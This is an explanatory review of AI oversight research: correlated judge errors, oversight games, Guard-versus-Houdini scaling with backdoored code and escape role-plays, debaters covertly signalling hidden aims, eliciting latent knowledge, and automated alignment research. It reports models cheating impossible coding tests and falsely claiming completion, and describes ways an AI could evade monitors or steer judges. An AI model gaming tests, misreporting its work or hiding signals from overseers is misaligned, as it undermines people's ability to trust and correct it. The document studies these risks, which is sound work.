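The usual way to measure a panel's value is to compare it with a smaller panel of independent judges. Suppose n judges each have an error rate of e, and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. (This ρ is unrelated to the ρ that measures stability in prover-estimator debate.) If ρ is 0, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely, and if ρ is 1, the judges are always wrong on the same questions. Two judges who are each wrong on 20% of questions are both wrong on 4% of questions if ρ is 0, and on about 19% if ρ is 0.95.

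*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the variance of the panel's average error as:

e(1 − e)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For m independent judges with the same error rate, the variance is e(1 − e)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to only about 1.05 independent judges, since 9/(1 + 8 × 0.95) ≈ 1.05.

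| Error correlation | Effective size of 9 judges | Effective size of 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The upper limit is 1/ρ, so a developer soon improves the panel more by finding judges who make different mistakes than by hiring more judges. *TRACE* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, but notes that the formula is an approximation that treats all judges as equally variable and equally correlated. The formula also doesn't show which mistakes the judges share. Debaters who learn to look for those mistakes could do much more damage than the average correlation suggests.

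### Correlations measured in language models

In 2026, researchers measured correlations mostly in panels of language models, which many developers use as judges in place of people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer for each pair.

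The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective panel size of 2.2. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have produced a correct majority about 94% of the time, even allowing for differences in difficulty between pairs. The panel's majority was correct only 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. All nine models were wrong about the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. On two similar datasets, the effective size was 2.4 and 2.5, and the best single model beat the panel on both. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

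Some of the correlation may come from how Kohli defined an error. People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so when all nine models differed from the majority view, their answers may sometimes have been reasonable. Counting those answers as errors would make the models' mistakes look more alike than they are.

Asking the same model several times is even less useful. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built juries from repeated answers by one model to 419 deliberately difficult comparisons. The correlation between errors in these answers was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models. With the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. The best three-model jury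 in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

None of these correlations were measured in people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that language models share training data and methods, and often belong to the same model family. People differ more in their education and experience, so their errors may be less correlated, but they also share misconceptions that a debater could exploit. People and models may also respond differently to debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that debate leads people, but not weaker AI models, to correct their judgements. The correlation that matters for debate is the one on questions that trained debaters choose. It could be higher than on ordinary questions, because debaters who face a jury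 win by finding mistakes that most of its members share.

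## Oversight as a game between unequal players

A juror in a debate hears every argument before voting, but someone overseeing an AI agent rarely sees everything it does. The agent may take hundreds of steps, such as sending emails or placing orders, and the overseer has time to check only a few. The agent may also have information about its next step that the overseer can't see. Researchers have modelled this kind of oversight as a game too, in which the overseer is a player who decides when to check.

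### Acting, asking and looking

A simple version comes from Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*. They leave the agent itself unchanged and add a layer of control around it. At each step the agent proposes an action, and two players choose at the same time:

- The AI either plays, which means going ahead, or asks for oversight.
- The human either trusts the AI or oversees it.

If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can approve the proposed action, replace it or shut the system down. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

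The human can't stop an AI that has chosen to play. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way because forced intervention is often impractical when an AI works largely on its own, and because they want to know what would make an AI ask voluntarily. They focus on people who trust an AI too much or can't keep up with it, rather than on an AI that deliberately resists control.

In the main version, both players receive the same reward:

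R = −λ·[unsafe action] − c_ask·[AI asks] − c_over·[human oversees]

Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In one simulation, λ is 50 and the other two costs are 0.1 each. If the proposed action is certain to be unsafe and oversight would replace it with a safe one, the shared payoffs are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **AI asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

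The best outcome is for the AI to ask and the human to oversee. This is an equilibrium, because a player who changed their choice alone would let the unsafe action through. But it is also an equilibrium for the AI to play and the human to trust. Asking lowers the payoff by 0.1 and achieves nothing if the human never oversees, and overseeing achieves nothing if the AI never asks. The players can therefore get stuck with a payoff of −50, even though both would prefer the −0.2 they get when the AI asks and the human oversees.

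The players can easily get unstuck. The AI does better by asking if there is more than a 0.2% chance that the human oversees, and the human does better by overseeing if there is more than that chance that the AI asks. Players who start by experimenting should therefore learn to cooperate on dangerous steps. On safe steps the −50 doesn't apply, so it is best for the AI to play and the human to trust, which they can do without any loss.

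Overman and Bayati prove that a safe equilibrium with as little oversight as possible exists if safety is achievable at all. They also cite a proof that players who learn independently reach an equilibrium in such games. Neither result shows that the players will reach the safe equilibrium, but they did in the simulations. In one simulation, an agent had to cross a grid where its usual route now ran through lava. The human could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so each correction was a random safe move. The players learned to avoid the lava completely, with the AI asking and the human overseeing on about 28% of steps.

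The other test used office and household tasks. In one, a user planning a party tells an assistant to unlock the house from 8 pm for everyone invited by email. The assistant should ask who counts as invited and when access should end. Overseeing only the two steps where these questions arise earns about 21 points on average, compared with −32 for never overseeing and about −18 for always overseeing. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model on such tasks, one as the AI and one as the human. On risky steps, the AI asked and the human oversaw about 99% of the time, and on safe steps each did so less than 4% of the time.

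This shows that two learners can agree on when to use oversight. It provides little evidence about real overseers, because the "human" was a language model and oversight always led to a safe next step.

### When more autonomy does no harm

Overman and Bayati also prove a guarantee for players whose rewards differ. If the AI gains by switching from asking to playing at some step, the human doesn't lose by it. This holds under two conditions:

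1. The game is a Markov potential game. Each player's total reward is then the sum of a shared part and a private part, and players can't affect their own private part.
2. The human's private part doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption.

Suppose switching to play raises the AI's total reward by 3. The switch can't change the private part of the AI's reward, so the shared part must have risen by 3. The human gets the same 3 points, plus the value of any time saved by not having to answer.

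Now suppose the human is a trainee who learns from the AI's questions and loses 5 points when the AI stops asking them. She ends up 2 points worse off even though the AI gains 3. The ask-burden assumption excludes cases like this.

If the human and the AI have identical rewards, both conditions hold, but the guarantee is trivial because whatever helps the AI helps the human by the same amount. Overman and Bayati also show that the ask-burden assumption can hold in a potential game with different rewards, where the human's only correction is to shut the system down. They assume that the human values the results of the proposed action at least as much as the AI does. This excludes the case overseers have most reason to fear, in which the AI wants to do something more than the human wants it done.

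The guarantee weakens if the rewards are only nearly identical. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the loss can reach 40 points, almost as much as the penalty for an unsafe action in the table.

The game assumes a highly rational human who sees the same situation as the AI, pursues the stated reward and learns when checking is worth the effort. People must also tell the designer which actions are unsafe, and systematic errors can enter through these judgments. If people wrongly judge an action safe, the reward contains no penalty for it. The AI then learns to play, the human learns to trust, and nobody checks the action again.

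### When each side knows something the other doesn't

An AI often knows more than its overseer about what its action will do, while the overseer knows more about which results matter. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds both kinds of private information to the game. A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which each round presents a new situation and actions don't affect later situations. This makes the mathematics manageable, but the game can't represent lasting effects, such as a toppled stack of goods blocking the next delivery.

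Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the load will probably fall. The operator can't see this. She values a retrieval from a sound shelf at +430 on average and one from a damaged shelf at −840. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the proposal looks worth accepting:

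0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

If the robot asks and the human doesn't take the question as a warning, she will still trust the robot. Asking carries a 100-point penalty, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls.

The outcome changes if both players understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer the hazard from the question, and she stops the retrieval. The robot puts the chance that she would object to the damage at 50%, and asking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 100/840, or about 12%. This arrangement improves the result by an average of 96 points per retrieval compared with never asking.

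The 12% threshold doesn't depend on how common hazards are. But an operator who ignores the meaning of the question will step in only if she already thinks the chance of a hazard is above 34%. Below that level, she allows harm that the robot predicted. The safer the robot's proposals usually are, the less likely she is to act on its question. The remedy also requires the robot to ask only when there is a real hazard, because if it asks every time, its questions don't help her tell whether there is one.

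Over repeated rounds with the same hazard, the operator can learn from results. In the warehouse she learns quickly, since 90% of retrievals from the damaged shelf end in a dropped or toppled load. Subtler hazards take much longer to detect. If a hazard raises the rate of failed retrievals only from 5% to 6%, and the operator initially puts the chance of a hazard at 10%, then by Tong's formula she would need roughly 1,500 to 1,750 retrievals on average before her estimate passed the 34% threshold.

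The robot can speed this up by asking even when it expects her to trust it. If she knows that it asks only about hazards, she will recognise the danger from the next round on, but asking leads to one more harmful retrieval. Tong proves that this can be better than never asking, but doesn't work out the best strategy over many rounds.

Tong's operator can ignore what a question implies, but she otherwise reasons very well. She knows how often each result follows a sound or a hazardous proposal, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. A real operator might instead blame every toppled stack on a careless night shift and learn nothing from them. The robot also shares her goals, so it has no reason to hide a hazard or raise a false alarm.

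### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study an AI that is trying to defeat oversight, and ask how the overseer's chances change as that AI becomes more capable. They call the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini. Each gets an Elo rating, as chess players do, and the ratings predict who will win:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

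E_H and E_G are the ratings of the Houdini and the Guard. The Guard has a 50% chance of winning if the ratings are equal and a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, if it is 400 points behind.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with skill in place of reward, and it has a similar weakness. Because the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings, the formula can't represent a Guard that beats most opponents but always loses to one particular trick.

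A model's skill at oversight can also differ from its general ability. Engels and colleagues rated each language model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini in four games, then compared these ratings with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected skill to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once more ability no longer helps. Results from a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy roughly followed this pattern.

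| Game | What the Guard must do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Helps both sides, villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right side after three rounds | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot hidden sabotage in a program | Helps both sides, saboteurs more | 10.0% |
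| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Helps the monitor but not the AI | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is in general ability, so the plain 9% figure doesn't apply directly. Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, and at 51.7% the judge barely does better.

The estimates also cover a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every check has to succeed. Suppose that skill rises point for point with general ability, and that a Guard and a Houdini of equal ability are evenly matched. A single check across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9% of the time. Two checks across 200-point gaps each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only about 6% of the time.

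A chain of checks helps when the game favours the Guard. If the Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, a single check succeeds 50% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 58%. Engels and colleagues used the number of checks, up to 20, that gave the best result for each of the four games.

### How far the fitted lines can be trusted

The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested and never level off. Engels and colleagues tested 14 models with Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so a chain that covers a 400-point gap must include models outside that range. The strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, so the data don't show whether the lines continue for later systems.

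The estimates could be wrong in either direction if performance levels off. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were better at writing sabotage that worked, but that sabotage was no harder to detect. Once nearly all of a model's attempts work, its advantage may stop growing, which would make the 10.0% figure too pessimistic. The figure could be too optimistic if reviewers stop improving first.

Training could also make the lines steeper. Engels and colleagues only instructed the models to deceive, and they acknowledge that training them to deceive would be more realistic. The flat line for debaters therefore doesn't show that debaters trained against a judge would stay equally easy to judge. Experiments on judge hacking can test how such training changes debaters.

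Multiplying the success rates along a chain assumes that one check's result doesn't affect the next. If each model passes its own blind spots on to the model it approves, one mistake could make every later check fail. Engels and colleagues note that dependence between steps could either compound errors or reduce them.

No people took part as overseers. To apply the results to people, a developer would have to reduce a human overseer to a rating, which leaves out what the person values or believes and when they get tired. Human bias may already be in the data, because Arena ratings come from people's votes and partly reflect what people like. Engels and colleagues suggest this may be why some weaker models didn't fit the expected pattern.

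They hope that more realistic versions of these games will eventually estimate the risk of losing control of a powerful AI. Even a fairly small risk matters if it recurs. If oversight of each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of failing, then after seven generations it is more likely than not to have failed at least once.

### Winning honestly with another aim

In all of these games, oversight succeeds if it leads to the right outcome. But *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can argue honestly for the right answer, win, and still use the debate for another purpose. The paper calls its framework strategic interactive oversight.

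In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true and supported by plenty of evidence. The debater chooses the evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, because it wants the judge to draw that conclusion too. The debate never tests that conclusion because nobody asked about the cause of the damage. This differs from judge hacking because the judge's verdict that the bridge is unsafe is correct.

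Holland and colleagues describe what such a debater wants as a sum of two terms:

U = Φ + λΨ

Φ measures success at the task, such as winning the debate. Ψ measures success at the hidden aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives that aim. The debater considers only strategies that win often enough, then chooses the one with the highest total. If many arguments would win, the hidden aim can determine which of them the judge hears.

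Holland and colleagues measure how much freedom this leaves using doubly-efficient debate, where the judge's rough check lets Alice slightly adjust the probabilities she states. She could move them all up if neglected maintenance caused the damage and down if it didn't. Each adjustment is too small to challenge successfully, but together they form a signal.

With small enough adjustments, Alice's chance of winning changes by at most about 1.3 percentage points. The amount of information that the debate reveals about the hidden fact, Ψ, grows at least in proportion to Δ²T before it levels off, where Δ is the size of each adjustment and T is the number of rounds. Within that range, doubling the number of rounds doubles the guaranteed minimum, and doubling the adjustment size quadruples it.

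The effect can be very slow. In the most favourable case the theorem covers, Alice can move each probability by only about 0.04 percentage points while keeping that assurance of winning, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 6 million rounds. The proof also requires steps with uncertain results, because Alice can't hide much in a step that is almost sure to go one way. The theorem shows that checking each claim for accuracy doesn't close the channel, but not that a debate of ordinary length would reveal much this way. An actual debater could also choose between whole arguments, as in the bridge example, and the theorem doesn't measure how much that would reveal.

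As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over recent rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds lets Bob prove steady shifts about a tenth the size of those he could prove from a single round, though the judge has to do more checking. Alice might avoid this by raising some probabilities and lowering others in a fixed pattern, which keeps her average error near zero. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied.

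Holland and colleagues were motivated partly by the fact that framing can change how people interpret true evidence. But their mathematics still represents the human as the human oracle, whose answers don't depend on how the evidence is framed. Ψ therefore measures what a debate reveals, whether or not the judge notices it or draws the intended conclusion. They mention an alternative measure, which is how close the judge's beliefs come to those the debater wants, but using it would require a model of how the judge forms beliefs from arguments.

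## The case against relying on any model of the evaluator

A model of how judges form beliefs from arguments would contain errors of its own, and a capable debater could exploit those too. Sceptics think every evaluator model, however detailed, has exploitable errors. They accept that such a model can describe people's judgements well on average, but doubt that this average accuracy matters much once a powerful system searches for high scores, predicts its evaluators instead of informing them, or produces work unlike anything people have judged before.

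### Selection finds the errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a well-known statement of the problem in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A reward model learns these errors along with the raters' preferences, and he concludes that a system that perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill them.

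If errors are predictable, it might seem easy to model them and subtract them. But a prediction of someone's verdict doesn't show which part of the verdict is error. The developer has to get that from somewhere else, if judgements alone can't reveal it, and will get some of it wrong. The argument then applies to the corrected scores:

1. No evaluator model is exactly right, so the corrected scores overrate some possible outputs.
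2. Training favours the outputs with the highest corrected scores, out of a very large number.
3. An overrated output scores higher than an equally good output that the model rates correctly.
4. The outputs that training favours are therefore likely to be overrated, and the model's accuracy on typical outputs says little about them.

Suppose an evaluator model is right about 99.99% of a million possible answers. The other 100 are bad answers that it scores above all the good ones. A weak system that tries ten answers at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding one of the 100. A system that can search all million will choose a bad answer every time, even though the evaluator model is just as accurate on average. Debaters exploit the same problem when they steer towards questions that people judge less accurately than average.

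Yudkowsky calls this Goodhart's curse, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Goodhart's Curse* explains that this can happen even when the errors aren't biased in one direction. In one example, an agent chooses between ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are typically off by about $2. The other five lose $20 each, and the estimates are typically off by about $100, as often too low as too high. If the errors follow bell curves, the agent will pick a losing action about 90% of the time, and its estimate of the chosen action will average nearly $100.

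*Goodhart's Curse* argues that if a developer tells the system that its scores are only estimates and that it should be cautious where it is uncertain, selection will find mistakes in how the developer defined the uncertainty. Suppose the developer defines human values as some property of human brains. While the system knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as useful evidence. Once it has studied brains thoroughly, it may conclude with confidence that the definition calls for giving everyone heroin, and objections will no longer alter that conclusion. An evaluator model is open to the same problem, because it also defines how to infer values from what people do.

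This argument is not a theorem, and *Goodhart's Curse* concedes that nobody has convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the curse applies. If scores and true quality both follow bell curves and tend to rise together, the highest-scoring option is still the best choice and will probably be very good. Serious failures require some bad options with unusually large errors, like the $100 errors in the example. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI is a candidate for such failures, because training never fully achieves its stated objective and that objective never exactly matches the intended goal. This makes the failures plausible but doesn't show how common they would be.

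Much of the risk also depends on how hard the system searches for high-scoring answers. One proposed remedy is mild optimisation, where the system doesn't seek the most extreme score. The usual RLHF penalty for diverging from the base model has a similar effect. But the base model was trained on text that includes plenty of flattery and salesmanship, so a persuasive wrong answer may incur only a small penalty.

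### Predicting the evaluator instead of reporting the truth

Lang and Forré's belief models need a source of truth about what the AI did. The obvious source is the AI itself, since it may represent facts that people can't see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why the AI's answers might be no better than people's own.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show under each possible plan, people rate the forecasts, and the AI carries out a plan whose forecast they would rate highly. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't forecast the video correctly. The developer therefore trains a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state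 and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training questions come from simple cases in which people are confident of the answer.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. Suppose there are 1,000 training questions and people answer 20 of them wrongly. The direct translator matches 980 of their answers and the human simulator matches all 1,000. If the developer leaves out those 20 questions, both reporters match all of the remaining 980 answers. The argument is:

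1. The developer trains the reporter on answers that people gave.
2. A human simulator matches these answers as well as a direct translator does, and better wherever people made mistakes.
3. A high training score therefore doesn't show which reporter the developer has.
4. The two give different answers when people can't tell what happened, which is when the developer most needs the truth.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to collect better data. One is to tamper with the camera in a way that would fool an ordinary viewer, then label the video correctly. A simulator of an ordinary viewer would fail this test, but a simulator of a very careful viewer would pass. Another is to have AI assistants teach people more about the world, perhaps with the help of debate. They assume for the sake of argument that debate and similar methods work as intended, but the AI might still exploit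 a physical effect in computer chips that people couldn't learn about within the developer's computing budget. This could happen because training a network to predict something can take much less computation than explaining it. A simulator of the best-informed person would then pass every test and still miss the tampering. The argument therefore applies to debate as well as to evaluator models.

Instead of improving the data, the developer could favour simpler or faster reporters, but this may favour a human simulator over a direct translator if the predictor's model is large enough. The direct translator has to find the diamond among all the details of the predictor's model, while the human simulator needs only a person's much coarser model of the world, so it may be both simpler and faster.

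The developer could also look for inconsistent answers. In one example, a certain action leads to tampering 49% of the time and to a safe diamond 1% of the time, so the camera shows a diamond in about half of cases. People don't know that the action causes tampering, so when they see the diamond, they think tampering and a safe diamond are equally likely. A human simulator would therefore report a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but almost no chance of both. A direct translator would treat the two events as independent. This difference could expose the simulator, but a reporter might learn to simulate a person and then adjust its answers to hide the pattern.

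The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals to recognise a human simulator by its similarity to a model known to predict people. One difficulty is that an honest reporter has to represent human concepts to answer in human terms, so it should also have some similarity to that model.

Lang and Forré's proposal to use features from a foundation model could fail in the same way. Their probe learns to predict scores from a copy of the model that shares the evaluator's beliefs. In that copy, "there is an error" and "a person would notice an error" always occur together, so the probe could rely on either. The two can differ in the original model, where a probe that relied on the second would reward the system for hiding its errors.

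Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases, rejecting a method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. Their argument shows that a developer can't rule out a human simulator by looking at training scores, but not that training would usually produce one. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and in 2021 they saw no sign that the problem was insurmountable.

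### Work unlike anything people have judged

A further argument would apply even to an AI that was under no pressure to please anyone:

1. Developers can test an evaluator model only on work that people have judged and for which somebody knows the right answer.
2. A superhuman system will produce arguments and mistakes of kinds that are missing from that work.
3. How people err about familiar work doesn't determine how they will err about unfamiliar work.
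4. The evaluator model's accuracy in tests therefore may not carry over to superhuman work.

Yudkowsky compares such work to an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. Even with the full design, they couldn't tell why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they didn't know. A detailed record of their mistakes about windmills wouldn't help anyone predict their mistakes about the air conditioner.

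In the MIRI list, he also argues that many problems will first appear in highly capable systems, possibly several at once after a sudden jump in ability. Researchers can try to produce these problems in weaker systems, but only the ones they foresee, and a fix that works in a weaker system might fail in a stronger one.

His strongest claim is that people couldn't check the plans that matter most, by which he means plans powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He thinks any such plan would depend on facts people don't know. This claim is much less convincing for other kinds of work. A proof in Lean, for example, can be very hard to find but easy for a computer to check. Someone who thinks the world can manage with less powerful systems could accept most of his argument and still use evaluator models to oversee those systems' work.

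### Undetected errors in automated safety research

Bowkis and colleagues give the fullest recent version of these concerns in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, and each generation helps people decide whether the next is safe to use. That decision rests on an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). They argue that the assessment could be disastrously wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage it.

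Researchers can't safely test a dangerous system by giving it a chance to cause serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it shows. People are often bad at this kind of judgement. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that an invisible medium carried light, although they had no evidence for it. Later experiments corrected that mistake, but a mistaken safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone corrected it.

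Human researchers make undetected errors too. The paper's abstract gives four reasons why those of AI agents may be harder to find:

- Training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
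- Solutions for superhuman systems may depend on arguments that people can't follow.
- Agents that share weights, data and training methods are likely to make the same mistakes.

The introduction adds that agents can produce far more research than people can carefully review. As evidence that current models already misreport their work, Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Errors like these are still fairly easy to catch, so the claim that reviewers would miss errors is a prediction about harder tasks, which these figures don't establish.

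### Combining evidence that shares assumptions

The assessment could be wrong even if every study behind it were sound. Suppose ten studies find no sign of scheming, and each had a 20% chance of missing it if it were present. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in 10 million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and will all miss scheming if that theory is wrong. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten miss scheming is at least 10%, even though each study's chance of missing it is still 20%.

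Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlation to the agents, the human reviewers, and the assumptions and methods that studies share. Some of it is easy to see, as when two studies use the same technique. But a group of studies can depend on each other even if no two are correlated, and the effective panel size calculated from pairwise correlations would not reflect this. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time.

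Relying on a few key studies would make the evidence easier to combine, but someone would have to choose them. If an agent chooses them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement.

### What the debate researchers reject

In the paper, Irving, Jacob Pfau and their two co-authors reject human approval as a sufficient training signal for tasks on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. They also think that careful selection of judges, better interfaces and structured group discussion probably won't be enough. The paper shouldn't be read as a rejection of scalable oversight, since Irving and Pfau also work on debate.

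Existing oversight methods, including debate, arguably have two gaps. First, breaking a hard question into parts still leaves some parts that require difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment is to a future system. Second, these methods have no satisfactory way to combine probabilities whose errors are correlated. In the original version of debate, a claim follows from its parts by deduction, but a safety assessment requires weighing many uncertain and overlapping pieces of evidence.

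Bowkis and colleagues still consider scalable oversight one of the two leading approaches. The other is to train systems on tasks that people can judge and rely on their skills to carry over to harder ones. They think breaking questions down is useful if people can judge the parts better than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true in alignment research. They call for new protocols that handle correlated evidence. Non-experts could test these protocols on tasks that experts can already judge reliably.

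### Replies to the sceptics

One reply starts from evidence that neural networks can learn well from bad labels. Researchers have trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with 20 random labels for every correct one, and the networks still performed well. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each image gets an average of three correct labels and two of each wrong one, so the correct label is still the most common. The networks also performed well when the errors were more often digits that are easy to confuse with the correct one, as long as the correct label remained the most common. When a wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%.

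This is good evidence that a high rate of random error needn't be fatal. But it doesn't apply when most evaluators share a misconception, because the wrong answer is then the most common label. OpenAI has also trained strong models on a weaker model's labels. Stronger models copied fewer of the weak model's mistakes, which suggests that copying is not inevitable. But strong models copied many more mistakes when the mistakes were easy to predict, as Yudkowsky says people's are.

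Refitting the evaluator model as the AI system changes can correct only the errors that somebody notices. If the system starts to exploit a known error, the developer can collect new judgements, correct the model and continue training. But suppose the system finds 100 ways to win undeserved approval and reviewers discover 90. Refitting can remove those 90, but the system keeps the other ten, and reviewers rate the results as good work in the new data. With each round of refitting, more of the remaining errors will be ones that people can't see. New judgements also help only if somebody knows the right answers.

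The most ambitious reply is that oversight may only have to work until AI systems can help build something better. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine relies on this hope. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the current agents may be able to do the research needed to make the next generation safe. The plan is most plausible at the start, when people still make most of the important judgements.

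Each assessment has to establish whether the next system is scheming. If that system will also do safety research, the assessment also has to show that people and agents will be able to evaluate its research well enough to judge its successor. A mistake about this could pass from one generation of systems to the next, and agents with similar training might all overlook it. Success with today's models is limited evidence, because they often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. Researchers can't yet test whether the same methods would work on a superhuman system that did neither.

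## Can an evaluator's errors be learned from their judgements?

The sceptics' argument starts from the claim that no evaluator model is exactly right. How much this matters depends on how accurate a model developers can build by studying people's judgements, and on how much harm the remaining inaccuracy does. Researchers have studied both questions mainly through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. The data are usually demonstrations, such as a person steering a vehicle. But choosing between two answers is also an action, so much of the theory applies to evaluators.

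### Different values, same choices

Suppose a reviewer compares pairs of programs. Whenever one is tidy but has a security hole and the other is untidy but secure, she picks the tidy one. At least three explanations fit:

| What she values | How she chooses | What an AI should write for her |
|---|---|---|
| Tidiness more than security | She picks the program she likes best | Tidy programs |
| Security more than tidiness | She picks the program that looks best, but misses the holes | Secure programs |
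| Untidy programs | She always picks the program she likes least | Untidy programs |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes such explanations as pairs (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person values. The planner p is how they turn those values into behaviour, including all their biases. A pair fits if p(R) is what the person does.

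For any behaviour and any set of values R, some planner (a rule that turns values into behaviour) would produce that behaviour from R. One can prove this by choosing a planner that ignores R and always produces the observed behaviour. The developer therefore can't use the data to rule out any set of values without assuming something about the planner.

The third row of the table reverses both parts of the first. If R gives the tidy program 5 points and the untidy one 2, a rational person picks the tidy one. A person who always picks the worst option also picks the tidy one if the values are −5 and −2. Both explanations predict the same choices, but an AI trained on the wrong one would aim for exactly what the person doesn't want. Changing the sign of every reward and every β in the standard formula is a special case of this reversal.

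More observation doesn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because they already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. In Lang and Forré's work, the ambiguity comes from evaluators who never see certain problems, and better-chosen examples can remove it. Such examples don't help in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, because the developer doesn't know the evaluator model.

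### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits contains enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three useless explanations come close to that minimum:

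- The person values nothing, and the planner is just a description of what they do.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person values doing anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

According to the second explanation, the reviewer never makes a mistake. If she approves a program with a security hole, she wanted to approve it.

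Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these three pairs are among the simplest that fit, and that the reversed pair (−p, −R) is about as simple as the true one. Both results hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as changing a sign. Simplicity still doesn't identify the true pair if it is measured by running time as well as program length.

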